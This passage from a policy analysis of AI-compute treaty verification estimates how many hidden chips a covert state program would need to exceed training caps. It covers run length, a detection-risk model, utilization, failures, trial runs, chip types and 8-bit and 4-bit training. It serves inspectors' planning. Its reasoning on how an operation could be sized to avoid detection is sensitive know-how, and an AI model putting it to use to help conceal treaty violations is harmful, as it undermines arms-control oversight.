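Most of the remaining limit comes from software, which contributes 0.405 of the total rate of 0.493. If the treaty stopped research on training methods and the other two rates stayed the same, the limit would rise to more than 11 years. If methods still doubled in efficiency every year, the limit would be about 15 months. A more effective research ban therefore gives covert developers less reason to keep their runs short, and inspectors can't rely as much on them doing so.

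The rule also assumes that the violator can buy newer chips by waiting. If inspectors have secured the supply chain, the violator may have only the chips it hid before the treaty began. Waiting would then give it better software but not better chips. If software improves by 50% a year, the best run length is 1/0.405, or about two and a half years.

Slower progress also helps inspectors, because the cap stays useful for longer. If methods improve threefold a year, negotiators have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep the same abilities out of reach, and the number of chips that inspectors can safely miss falls with it. At 50% a year, they have to cut it by only a third. If the cap starts at the same level in both cases and violators train for as long as the rule suggests, slower progress means inspectors can safely miss fewer chips at first, but more after about two and a half years.

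### Detection as a risk that builds up

A violator doesn't know in advance whether inspectors will find a run in its first week or not for years, so it is more realistic to treat detection as a risk that builds up for as long as the run continues. The model below rests only on assumptions, since there are no records of covert training runs to test it against.

Suppose that N hidden chips face a yearly detection risk of b × N^a. The constant b sets the general level of risk, and the exponent a determines how steeply the risk rises with the size of the operation. If the run takes W H100-years, it lasts W / N years. The risk that accumulates over the whole run is

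R = b × N^a × (W / N) = b × W × N^(a − 1),

and the probability that inspectors find the run before it ends is 1 − e^(−R).

If a is above 1, R grows with N, and the violator is safer with a small operation that runs for a long time. If a is below 1, R shrinks as N grows, and a large, short run is safer. If a is 1, R depends only on the total amount of computing.

The next table applies this to a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 800 H100-years. The assumed yearly risk of 0.3 for 800 H100e is only illustrative.

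| Exponent a | 400 H100e for 2 years | 800 H100e for 1 year | 1,600 H100e for 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 26% | 19% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 26% | 35% |

The exponent a depends on how the program might be caught. An informant in the ministry that runs it is about equally likely to talk whether it has 400 chips or 1,600, so a is close to 0 for that risk. The number of technicians who know about the program probably grows more slowly than the number of chips, so a is between 0 and 1 for the risk that one of them talks. If the state spreads its chips over many similar small sites and inspectors might find any of them by chance, doubling the number of sites doubles the risk, and a is about 1. The exponent rises above 1 when a single building approaches the size at which its power use would reveal it.

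In practice several of these risks operate together, and a changes with size. A very small operation gains from growing, because it finishes sooner and informants have less time to talk. Beyond some size, further growth makes it too conspicuous. The violator is least likely to be caught at the size where the yearly risk divided by the number of chips is lowest, and that size doesn't depend on the cap.

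For example, suppose that informants and intercepted messages create a yearly risk of detection of 0.1 at any size, and that the risk from being conspicuous grows with the square of the number of chips, reaching 0.1 a year at 1,000 H100e. The safest size is then 1,000 H100e. At that size, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take a month and have a 2% chance of being detected. The chance would rise to 15% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take almost ten months, and to 80% for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take eight years. To finish the largest run faster, a violator would have to use more chips and accept an even higher risk.

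The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If the cap is low, a violator with enough chips can finish its run before inspectors have much chance of noticing, but breaking a high cap takes a long run, a conspicuous number of chips, or both.

The model leaves out the risk of acquiring the chips. A state that smuggles them in takes that risk once per chip, no matter how long it uses them, which favors using fewer chips for a longer run. Periodic inspections favor using more chips for a shorter run, because a short enough run can start and finish between two inspections.

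### Six months, one year and two years

The right concealment period depends on the treaty, but three periods cover the reasonable cases. The last column of the table shows the constant monthly chance of detection that would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding a run before the period ended.

| Planning period | Main reason for it | H100e that reach 10^25 FLOP | Detection chance needed per month |
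|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About as long as Falcon-180B's run, and twice as long as most of the largest runs | 1,600 | 32% |
| 1 year | Near the top of Epoch AI's range for the longest sensible run at current rates | 800 | 17% |
| 2 years | The longest sensible run if a treaty slows progress | 400 | 9% |

Six months is a fair assumption while progress continues at its present pace, since the rule then gives a limit of two to nine months. It also allows for a violator that is slower than the leading companies. Once a treaty has slowed progress, inspectors would need another reason to expect short runs, most obviously that they would find any longer run. A 32% chance of detection every month would be hard to achieve when the target may be a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

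A one-year maximum for a covert run is a reasonable assumption under a treaty that slows progress only moderately. The Epoch AI member who commented on the 2023 study expected a limit of about a year to be roughly binding, but only while chips and methods kept improving as fast as they had in recent years. A strict treaty is meant to stop that rapid improvement, so the limit may not hold under one.

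Two years is therefore the safest of the three for setting a tolerance under a strict treaty. A state with a few hundred hidden chips and no competitors would have little reason to stop after six months, and planning for two years instead lowers the number of chips inspectors can miss by only a factor of four. No developer in Epoch AI's database has trained a model for two years, though, and a covert program would have to keep its staff silent and replace chips as they failed. Inspectors could plan for a shorter period if they showed in exercises that they can find hidden chips sooner, for instance by searching for test sites set up by a cooperating government.

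A covert run could last longer than two years. If the treaty actually stopped research on training methods, a violator could run for four years, and 200 H100e would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP.

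## Utilization, breakdowns and trial runs

The tables so far assume that training uses 40% of the chips' peak speed and that a state's first attempt succeeds. In training runs published in 2025 and 2026, utilization ranged from about 14% to more than 50%, and AI companies use several times as much compute for research as for the runs that produce their models.

### Where the speed goes

Engineers measure efficiency by model FLOP utilization (MFU). They multiply the tokens processed per second by the FLOP the model needs per token, about six per parameter, and divide by the chips' combined peak speed. Extra arithmetic, such as repeating a calculation to save memory, doesn't count. MFU usually covers the periods when training is running. A second measure, goodput, is the share of total time spent on progress the developer keeps. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides a model's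 training compute by the product of the two to find how much hardware capacity a run uses. Utilization in the chip formula is the same product, U = MFU × goodput.

Even when a chip only multiplies matrices, the main operation in training, it runs below its advertised peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, cites a best achievable rate of 794.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the H100, about 80% of that peak.

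Memory causes further losses. Numbers must move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, which sit idle if the numbers arrive late. Memory space is also limited, because the software must keep the intermediate results of each prediction until it has adjusted the parameters. If they don't fit, it discards them and recalculates them. In a test reported in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), recalculating everything reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and speed by about a fifth.

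Exchanging results between chips that share a model causes a further loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 10 to 15% for 64 chips. If developers divide the model into consecutive stages, the later stages sit idle at the start of a batch and the earlier ones at the end. With p stages and a batch split into m portions, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the working time. Four stages and 16 portions give 3/16, or 19%. Chips also wait for the slowest one in their group, and Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that one slow chip could hold up thousands of others.

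Finally, a breakdown can stop the whole run. The next table multiplies typical losses together.

| Cause of loss | Speed kept at this step | Share of peak speed left |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication below peak | 80% | 80% |
| Communication between chips | 87.5% | 70% |
| Idle stages | 80% | 56% |
| Recalculation to save memory | 80% | 45% |
| Breakdowns and restarts | 90% | 40% |

The percentages come from different systems, and a good engineer can avoid some of the losses or overlap them with useful work. But these figures show how a run with no serious fault can end up at 40% utilization.

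### What large runs achieve

Like DeepSeek-V3, most large models are now mixtures of experts (MoE), which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. The chips still have to hold every expert, so a larger model needs more chips and more communication, while the arithmetic per token barely grows. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, explains that the chips then have too little computation to do during communication, so they spend time waiting for data.

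Experts also receive uneven amounts of work. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *BaGuaLu-2* that the load was clearly uneven in about 2.9% of training steps, by as much as 2.6-fold. Such an imbalance can overflow a chip's memory and crash the run. In their test on 512 chips, leaving enough free memory to prevent crashes lowered MFU from 30.0% to 24.6%.

| Model or test | Year | Chips | MFU | U over the whole run |
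|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (not MoE) | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 41% | At least 0.37 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 2025 | About 6,000 Huawei Ascend | 30% | At most 0.30 |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | Nvidia A100 | 21% | At most 0.21 |
| BaGuaLu-2 test | 2026 | 12,288 from an unnamed vendor | 35% | 0.35 |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 Nvidia GB300 | 18% | 0.14 |

Llama 3.1 and ByteDance's MegaScale run are both old by the field's standards, and neither involved a mixture of experts. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2% utilization for the MegaScale run, which used 12,288 chips.

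The most detailed recent account is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the company Reflection. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token. MFU was 21% when training ran smoothly and 18% with the slow periods after restarts included, and goodput was 77%. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives a U of 0.14. As a check, the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the 21.9 days of the run, which gives a U of 0.13. Doing the same work in a year would take about 270 H100e at 40% utilization, or about 840 at Beam's efficiency.

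Better software can recover part of the loss. Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI reached 858 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip with a 1.2-trillion-parameter MoE model on up to 512 Nvidia B300 chips. That is about 38% of the chip's 16-bit peak, although they did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit. The figure is their best measurement and doesn't account for breakdowns.

Chinese chips now reach utilization in the same range, but getting there takes skilled work. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that engineers raised MFU on Ascend chips from 18.9% to 30.0%, mainly by reorganizing communication and memory use. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that a team needed twelve software patches to get 16 Ascend chips to run two already trained models correctly, and that chip faults kept recurring.

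The lowest figure is for xAI, one of the largest developers. The Information reported in 2026 that the company's MFU was around 11% across roughly 500,000 chips, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low but said most competitors found it hard to exceed 40%. The 11% figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because companies' chips also stand idle while researchers decide what to do next.

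These inefficiencies don't reflect a physical limit at the scale of the proposed caps. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) modeled three-month runs and found that moving data seriously lowers utilization only above about 10^28 FLOP, ten times the highest cap. A covert run under a low cap would also need far fewer chips than the runs in the table, so it would need less communication between chips. *Deep Ignorance* reported 56% utilization on H100s with small models that weren't mixtures of experts.

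U also depends on the violator's choice of model. Developers accept a low MFU from a mixture of experts because it usually gives a better model for the same compute. But the cap is on operations, and chips perform those faster when training a simpler model. Inspectors who want the smallest number of chips that could reach the cap should therefore use the utilization of a simple model, even if a violator would probably prefer a mixture of experts.

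### Breakdowns and spare parts

During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. About 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, and software bugs caused about 13%. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* counts all 419 as failures and gets one per 50,000 chip-hours. Counting only the hardware problems gives one per 65,000.

Other runs have had very different rates. The last column below scales each rate to 10,000 chips running for a year, or 88 million chip-hours.

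| Run | Observed interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption | Interruptions for 10,000 chips in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM360 K2 | About one hardware problem a week on 480 chips | 81,000 | 1,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 chips | 51,000 | 1,700 |
| Beam | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days on 6,144 chips | 31,000 | 2,800 |
| Typical Meta job with 1,024 chips | One every 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 11,000 |

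The K2 figure comes from *LLM360 K2* (2025) and the last row from *TrainMover* (2024). Early large runs varied as widely in how often they broke down. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's OPT-175B had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 chips, while BLOOM had one or two chip failures a week on 384 chips.

Developers limit the damage by saving the state of the model regularly, so that they can go back to the last saved copy, or checkpoint. Frequent saving takes time and infrequent saving risks more lost work. Suppose that saving takes c hours and happens every t hours, and that g chips each fail at a rate of λ per hour. Epoch AI estimates the share of time lost as

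c/t + g × λ × t/2,

which is smallest when t = √(2c/(g × λ)). For 10,000 chips that each fail once in 50,000 hours, g × λ is 0.2 failures an hour. If saving takes 2.5 seconds, as Epoch AI estimated for Llama 3.1, the best interval is five minutes and the loss is 1.7%. With slower storage that took a minute, the loss would be 8%.

The formula leaves out the time spent restarting, which can be the larger loss. Beam's median restart took 9.7 minutes, but the chips then took another 50 minutes to reach 95% of full speed. The run lost about five of its 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work. The other 3.3 days average 47 minutes per interruption. If 10,000 chips broke down as often as Beam's and lost 47 minutes each time, they would lose a quarter of the year. Experienced operators do far better. Reflection raised goodput to 92.3% for the last fifth of the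 run by fixing its software and fault detection, and ByteDance kept 9,600 chips training for 97% of a three-month period, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

A covert site might also be unable to replace broken parts. LLM360 kept four spare servers for the 60 in use, and Reflection left two of the 18 servers in each rack free for lower-priority jobs. A state without a supply of new chips would have to take spares from its hidden stock.

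Meta's data give a rough upper limit on chip losses. The chips and their memory caused 268 of the 419 interruptions. If each of these destroyed a chip, about a tenth of the stock would fail in a year. A state that could move working chips between servers would then need 6% more chips at the start of a one-year run, or 11% more for a two-year run. If it had to retire a whole server of eight whenever one chip failed, it would lose about a third of its capacity over one year and half over two. Many faults don't destroy a chip, so the real losses should be smaller. But new installations tend to have more faults, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes for model training on a new cluster.

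Breakdowns are a serious burden only for a violator trying to break one of the higher caps. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a one-year run needs only about 80 H100e, and a group of that size would be interrupted once every 26 days at Llama 3.1's interruption rate.

### Experiments and failed runs

Before a developer starts its final run, it tests designs, settings and data on smaller models, and some larger attempts fail. The trial-run factor k adds this work to the estimate. Developers rarely publish how much compute this work uses. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, lists the chip-hours behind each stage of the released model but leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches.

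The best evidence comes from company accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared what three companies spent on R&D computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
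| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Each implied value is one divided by the share. The values are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and an MFU of 15 to 35% to estimate what the Chinese companies' runs cost. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and would be about 12% without it.

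These values are probably too high for a state that wants one model, because a company's research budget also pays for ideas for later models, synthetic data and models it never releases. The values also compare spending on chips. If k compared FLOP instead, it would be lower, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. But spending is the more useful measure for counting hidden chips. The formula applies the final run's utilization to all the work, so it gives the right number of chips only if k includes the extra chip time that inefficient experiments need.

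Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks to train Beam further after pretraining, which took roughly twice the chip time of pretraining. A state that wanted a useful model would have to plan for something similar. But it would already have broken a pretraining cap by then, so an estimate of the chips needed for the violation should exclude later training.

Copying a known recipe reduces k. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders can learn which ideas are worth trying from publications, rumors and the leaders' own models. MiniMax's accounts fit this explanation but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Developers of open models also publish much of what a copier needs, including model dimensions, training settings and software. Meta had few sudden jumps in error while training Llama 3.1 405B and never had to intervene to rescue the run,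 so a copier using the same recipe might well succeed the first time.

Simulation can replace some of the remaining experiments. Huawei's engineers used a simulator to compare about 10,000 configurations of Pangu Ultra MoE. In the two tests they reported on real chips, the simulator's predicted time for a training step was within about 11% of the measured time.

Only trials too large or too revealing to declare would need hidden chips. Runs below a hundredth of the cap need no advance approval under either MIRI's draft treaty or *A Narrow Path*, so a state could in principle run small trials openly on declared chips, unless the treaty also restricted research on training methods. It could also have run them before the treaty took effect.

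A covert program could also have a higher k because its engineers can't ask a chip vendor or outside experts for help, and they might have to adapt a published recipe to unfamiliar or mixed chips. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the Colossus 1 data center was a poor fit for training xAI's Grok models because it mixed chip types, and that Anthropic was using it to run finished models instead. A mix of smuggled chips could cause similar trouble.

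### Whether a covert run can afford to be inefficient

A state doesn't need to earn back what it spends on chips, so it could accept lower utilization than a company would. Reflection trained a good model at 14% utilization. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a drop in utilization from 40% to 15% raises the number of chips needed for a one-year run from 80 H100e to about 210. At the price used earlier, roughly $31,000 per chip, the extra chips would cost about $4 million, which is trivial for a government.

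Secrecy gives the state a different reason to use its chips efficiently. Each halving of U doubles the chips it must acquire or the time it must keep them running. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a fall in U to 15% raises the number of chips needed from 800 H100e to about 2,100. The extra chips need more technicians and more power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips' maximum power rises from about 0.6 to 1.5 megawatts, before cooling. The actual increase would be smaller because idle chips draw less power, but swings in demand can also be conspicuous. Meta saw power use rise or fall by tens of megawatts when all its chips paused or resumed together.

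The detection model from the discussion of run length gives a rough estimate of the added risk of detection. For a fixed number of chips, the accumulated risk is proportional to the H100-years that the run takes, so halving U doubles that risk. A run with a 26% chance of detection would then have a 45% chance. A larger k raises the risk in the same way.

A state also can't make up for inefficiency by buying more chips if inspectors control the supply. If it has 1,000 hidden H100e, it has to use them well or train for longer. Whether it can tolerate low utilization therefore depends mostly on the cap. Under a cap low enough that a fall in utilization raises the requirement from 80 H100e to 210, the chips still fit in a single room and the waste hardly matters. At 10^27 FLOP, the same fall raises the requirement from 80,000 H100e to more than 210,000, and the state would have strong reasons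 to hire better engineers.

Inspectors can't count on a violator being inefficient, because they can't measure U at a site they haven't found. A violator can also become more efficient, as the improvements at Reflection and Huawei show. Cochran and Paine argued that a plutonium threshold should assume a skilled violator, and the same reasoning applies here.

### Values for the estimate

A reasonable range for U is 0.15 to 0.50, with a middle value of 0.35. The low value is close to Beam's. The middle value is near the BaGuaLu-2 test's and slightly below Llama 3.1's. The high value is for a simple model on a small, well-run cluster, and is the 56% MFU in *Deep Ignorance* lowered to allow for some breakdowns.

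A suitable low value for k is 1.2, which allows a copier two trial runs, each with a tenth of the final run's compute. A middle value of 2 means that experiments and failures take as much chip time as the final run, for instance because one full attempt produces a useless model. The high value of 5 is a little above MiniMax's 4.4. Values of 8 to 10 fit companies with broad research programs and would be too high for a single covert model.

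| | Skilled violator | Middle case | Struggling violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| k | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Chips needed, compared with U = 0.40 and k = 1 | 0.96 times | 2.3 times | 13 times |
| H100e to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year | 770 | 1,800 | 11,000 |

The skilled violator's higher utilization almost exactly offsets the compute used by its trial runs, so it needs about as many chips as the earlier tables show. Those tables can therefore serve as estimates for a skilled violator, while a less skilled one would need more than twice as many chips.

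## Chip generation and number format

Inspectors have to convert a hidden stock, which may include chips of several makes and ages, to H100 equivalents (H100e) before they can compare it with any estimate. A chip's H100e value is its peak speed divided by the H100's, and a stock's value is the sum over its chips. This conversion leaves out memory, power and the links between chips. It also depends on the number format, because the newest chips gain far more speed from 8-bit arithmetic than older ones do.

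### Seven chips compared

| Chip | First shipped | 16-bit peak (10^12 FLOP/s) | H100e | Memory | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 0.32 | 80 GB | 400 W |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 990 | 1 | 80 GB | 700 W |
| Nvidia GB200 (each GPU) | 2024 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 192 GB | 1,200 W |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 4.0 | 288 GB | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 2,300 | 2.3 | 192 GB | About 1,100 W |
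| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 400–800 | 0.4–0.8 | 128 GB | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 425 | 0.43 | 112 GB | 600 W |

With these values, a stock of 1,000 A100s, 500 H100s and 72 Rubins comes to 315 + 500 + 291, or about 1,100 H100e.

Rubin is Nvidia's newest chip generation, and the company lists it as available now. Its advertised 4-bit speed of 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s assumes that the chip skips zeros in the data. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that many engineers doubt this will work well. A treaty should use dense speeds, which don't rely on skipping zeros. Rubin's is 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

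Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a speed of 42.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a group of 9,216 Ironwood chips, or 4.6 × 10^15 each. These are 8-bit speeds, and halving the per-chip speed gives the 16-bit figure in the table. When Google announced the chip in 2025, it said a full group draws nearly 10 MW, or about 1.1 kW per chip.

Sources disagree by a factor of two about the speed of the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 780 to 800 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 800. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says Huawei cut the 910C's specifications to match those of its predecessor, the 910B, possibly because of manufacturing problems. The 910B reaches at most 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A stock of 10,000 910Cs could therefore equal either 4,000 or 8,000 H100e, and cautious inspectors would assume the higher figure.

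The Ascend 950PR is newer than the 910C, but it is slower in 16-bit arithmetic than most estimates of the 910C's speed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reduced the two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably because its Chinese manufacturer can make smaller pieces with fewer defects.

For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 8,000 H100-years at 40% utilization. A violator would need the following numbers of chips to finish it in one year.

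| Chip | Chips needed | Power of the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 25,400 | 10 MW |
| H100 | 8,000 | 5.6 MW |
| GB200 | 3,200 | 3.8 MW |
| Rubin | 1,980 | 3.6–4.6 MW |
| Ironwood | 3,400 | 3.7 MW |
| Ascend 910C | 9,900–19,800 | – |
| Ascend 950PR | 18,600 | 11 MW |

The number of chips varies 13-fold, and the power about threefold.

### Power per H100e

Published figures for the power behind one H100e range from 0.6 to 1.5 kW, mainly because they cover different equipment. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives the H100 chip 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, which works out to 0.7 kW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports more than 10 GW for the world's stock, or about 0.7 kW per H100e. Epoch AI calculates power from the chips' own ratings, so this figure also leaves out the rest of the data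 center.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100e draw 10 MW, or 1 kW each, and cite Nvidia's data sheet for a server with eight H100s. The server's rated maximum is 10.2 kW, or almost 1.3 kW per chip, so they have rounded down to well below that. Cooling and power conversion add more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, which gives 1.4 kW per H100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus data center at 300 MW and 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025, which gives a similar 1.5 kW per H100e.

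| What the figure covers | kW per H100e |
|---|---|
| H100 chip alone | 0.7 |
| H100 server at its rated maximum | 1.3 |
| Whole site with H100s and similar chips | 1.4–1.5 |
| Whole site with Rubins | 0.6 |
| Cabinet of Ascend 950DTs, before cooling | Up to 2.8 |

The Rubin figure comes from NVIDIA's plan for a 100 MW site with 40,000 of the chips, or 2.5 kW per chip. The last row is an upper bound. Huawei lists a 100 kW power supply for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs, a sister chip of the 950PR. The fastest version of the chip is equivalent to about 0.55 H100e, so the cabinet is equivalent to only about 35 H100e.

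In the worked example, a site with 8,000 H100s would draw about 12 MW, while one with 1,980 Rubins would draw 5 MW. That difference could decide whether inspectors find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite surveillance reliable above 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. With Rubins, a site could hold about 16,000 H100e before it drew 10 MW.

### Training with shorter numbers

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, and shorter numbers are quicker to move, so chips can process more of them per second. But shorter numbers must be rounded more coarsely, which loses information. In a common 8-bit format, the next value above 1 is 1.125, so if training added 0.01 to a parameter of 1, the result would round back to 1 and the model would not learn from such small adjustments.

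Training software uses short numbers only where they do little harm. It keeps a more precise copy of every parameter and applies training updates to that copy. For matrix multiplications, it divides each small block of numbers by a shared scale factor so that the block fits the format's narrow range, then rounds the numbers to 8 or 4 bits. It adds up the products at higher precision.

DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models before using it for V3. In its December 2024 technical report, the company said that over about a trillion tokens of training, the models' prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. Ant Group, another Chinese company, trained its trillion-parameter model Ling-1T mostly in 8-bit in 2025 and measured a difference of at most 0.1%. Epoch AI believes major AI labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training.

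The evidence for 4-bit training is newer. In September 2025, Nvidia researchers reported training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the multiplications in 4-bit. It scored 62.6% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the same as a copy trained in 8-bit. Nvidia then used the method for Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026. That model uses 12 billion parameters per token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb and exceeds the lowest proposed cap.

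These comparisons come from companies that had already chosen the format, and Nvidia also sells the chips that benefit from it. No developer has published two runs near 10^26 FLOP that differ only in number format, because the second would cost as much as the first and produce nothing new. The case for 8-bit training is still strong, since companies have relied on it for expensive models. There is good evidence for 4-bit training at about 10^24 FLOP, but it is unproven at the higher caps.

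### What short numbers do to the chip count

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a violator training in 8-bit could reach the treaty's cap with half as many H100s as in 16-bit. The gain is larger on Rubin, which is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in 16-bit and 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of the multiplication circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones, because it expects most training to move to the shorter formats.

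The next table gives the number of chips needed to complete the same 10^26 FLOP run in one year, if training reaches 40% of the peak speed in each format. A dash means the chip has no fast floating-point format of that length.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 25,400 | – | – |
| H100 | 8,000 | 4,000 | – |
| GB200 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 790 |
| Rubin | 1,980 | 450 | 230 |
| Ironwood | 3,400 | 1,700 | – |
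| Ascend 950PR | 18,600 | 9,900 | 5,100 |

Real savings would be smaller, because shorter numbers mainly speed up the multiplications. In the earlier breakdown of typical losses, a run at 40% utilization spent about half its time multiplying, at 80% of peak speed. Doubling the multiplication speed would shorten that run by only a quarter. On Rubin, where 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, the run would be 39% shorter. Shorter numbers also take less time to move, so the gain can exceed these figures, but Ant Group reported a speedup of only a little over 15%.

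Even so, inspectors should plan for the full halving on H100s, since a skilled team could come close to it by redesigning its software around the format. For Rubin, the 8-bit column is better read as a lower bound. The Allen Institute for AI team that used 8-bit for part of its arithmetic reached only about 38% of its chips' 16-bit peak, and so a smaller share of their 8-bit peak.

### When memory or links are the limit

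Peak speed measures how fast a chip can calculate when the data is already in place. Nvidia's H20, made to comply with American export rules for China, has 96 GB of memory, more than an H100, but only about 15% of the H100's speed. Under a unit based on speed, the H20 counts as a weak chip, but it is much more useful for running finished models than its speed suggests, because running them depends more on memory.

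A cluster may have too little memory to hold the model, which becomes more likely as chips get faster. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, five Rubins could in theory do the arithmetic in a year with 8-bit numbers, but together they have 1.44 terabytes of memory, slightly less than the 1.5 that the best model for that compute needs. With 4-bit numbers, three Rubins would be fast enough, but they have only 0.86 terabytes, so the violator would have to train a smaller model on more text. At 10^26 FLOP this problem disappears, because the best model needs about 15 terabytes and 450 Rubins have 130.

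Memory may also be too slow. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. In 16-bit, the chip has to move three matrices of n² numbers at two bytes each, or 6n² bytes, so it performs n/3 operations for every byte it moves. An H100 can do 990 × 10^12 operations a second and move about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second, or 300 operations per byte, so memory limits its speed when n is below about 900. For Rubin in 8-bit, the same calculation gives a limit near 1,400, even though its memory is almost six times as fast. Large models mostly use bigger matrices than this, but the experts in a mixture-of-experts model can be small enough for memory to limit a fast chip.

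Specifications can change between announcement and delivery. In 2025 Nvidia advertised a memory speed of 13 terabytes a second for Rubin, and it later raised its target to 22. In February 2026 Chu and colleagues expected early shipments to be closer to 20, because suppliers were struggling to meet the target. Nvidia now lists 19.2.

The speed of the links between chips matters whenever a model or its training data is split among them. For example, 80 H100s in ten servers could train a model with 30 billion parameters, updating it after every 4 million tokens. Each batch would take about 23 seconds to compute. Each server would then send about 120 gigabytes to combine its updates with the others'. This would take about 0.3 seconds on the fast network normally sold with such servers, but 96 seconds on an office network at 10 gigabits per second. On the office network, the chips would be idle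 most of the time unless the software sent less data.

Rubin chips exchange data at 3 terabytes a second within a rack of 72 but at only 0.45 outside it, so loose chips are less useful than the same chips in their original racks. Scher and Thiergart propose using this dependence on links for monitoring. Inspectors could let groups of perhaps 128 declared chips keep their fast internal links but restrict the connections between groups. The chips could then still serve customers but could not train a large model efficiently. Inspectors could not enforce this limit on hidden chips.

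### Old stock or new

If inspectors track all new chips from the factory, a violator can hide only chips made before the treaty began, so the treaty's start date determines the newest generation of chips a violator could hide.

Old chips are easier to lose track of because they have had more time to change hands, and a small buyer can install an eight-chip server almost anywhere. Nvidia had sold four million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. But old chips also wear out. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so the first A100s are already at the end of theirs. A violator with no new supply would be losing its older chips when it needed them.

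New chips make up most of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia sells in 2026 are worth 23 million H100e, compared with a little over 15 million for every chip in the world at the start of the year. Both totals give credit for 8-bit speed. Rubin is adding to this quickly. It earned $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), and Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 chips (Park, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

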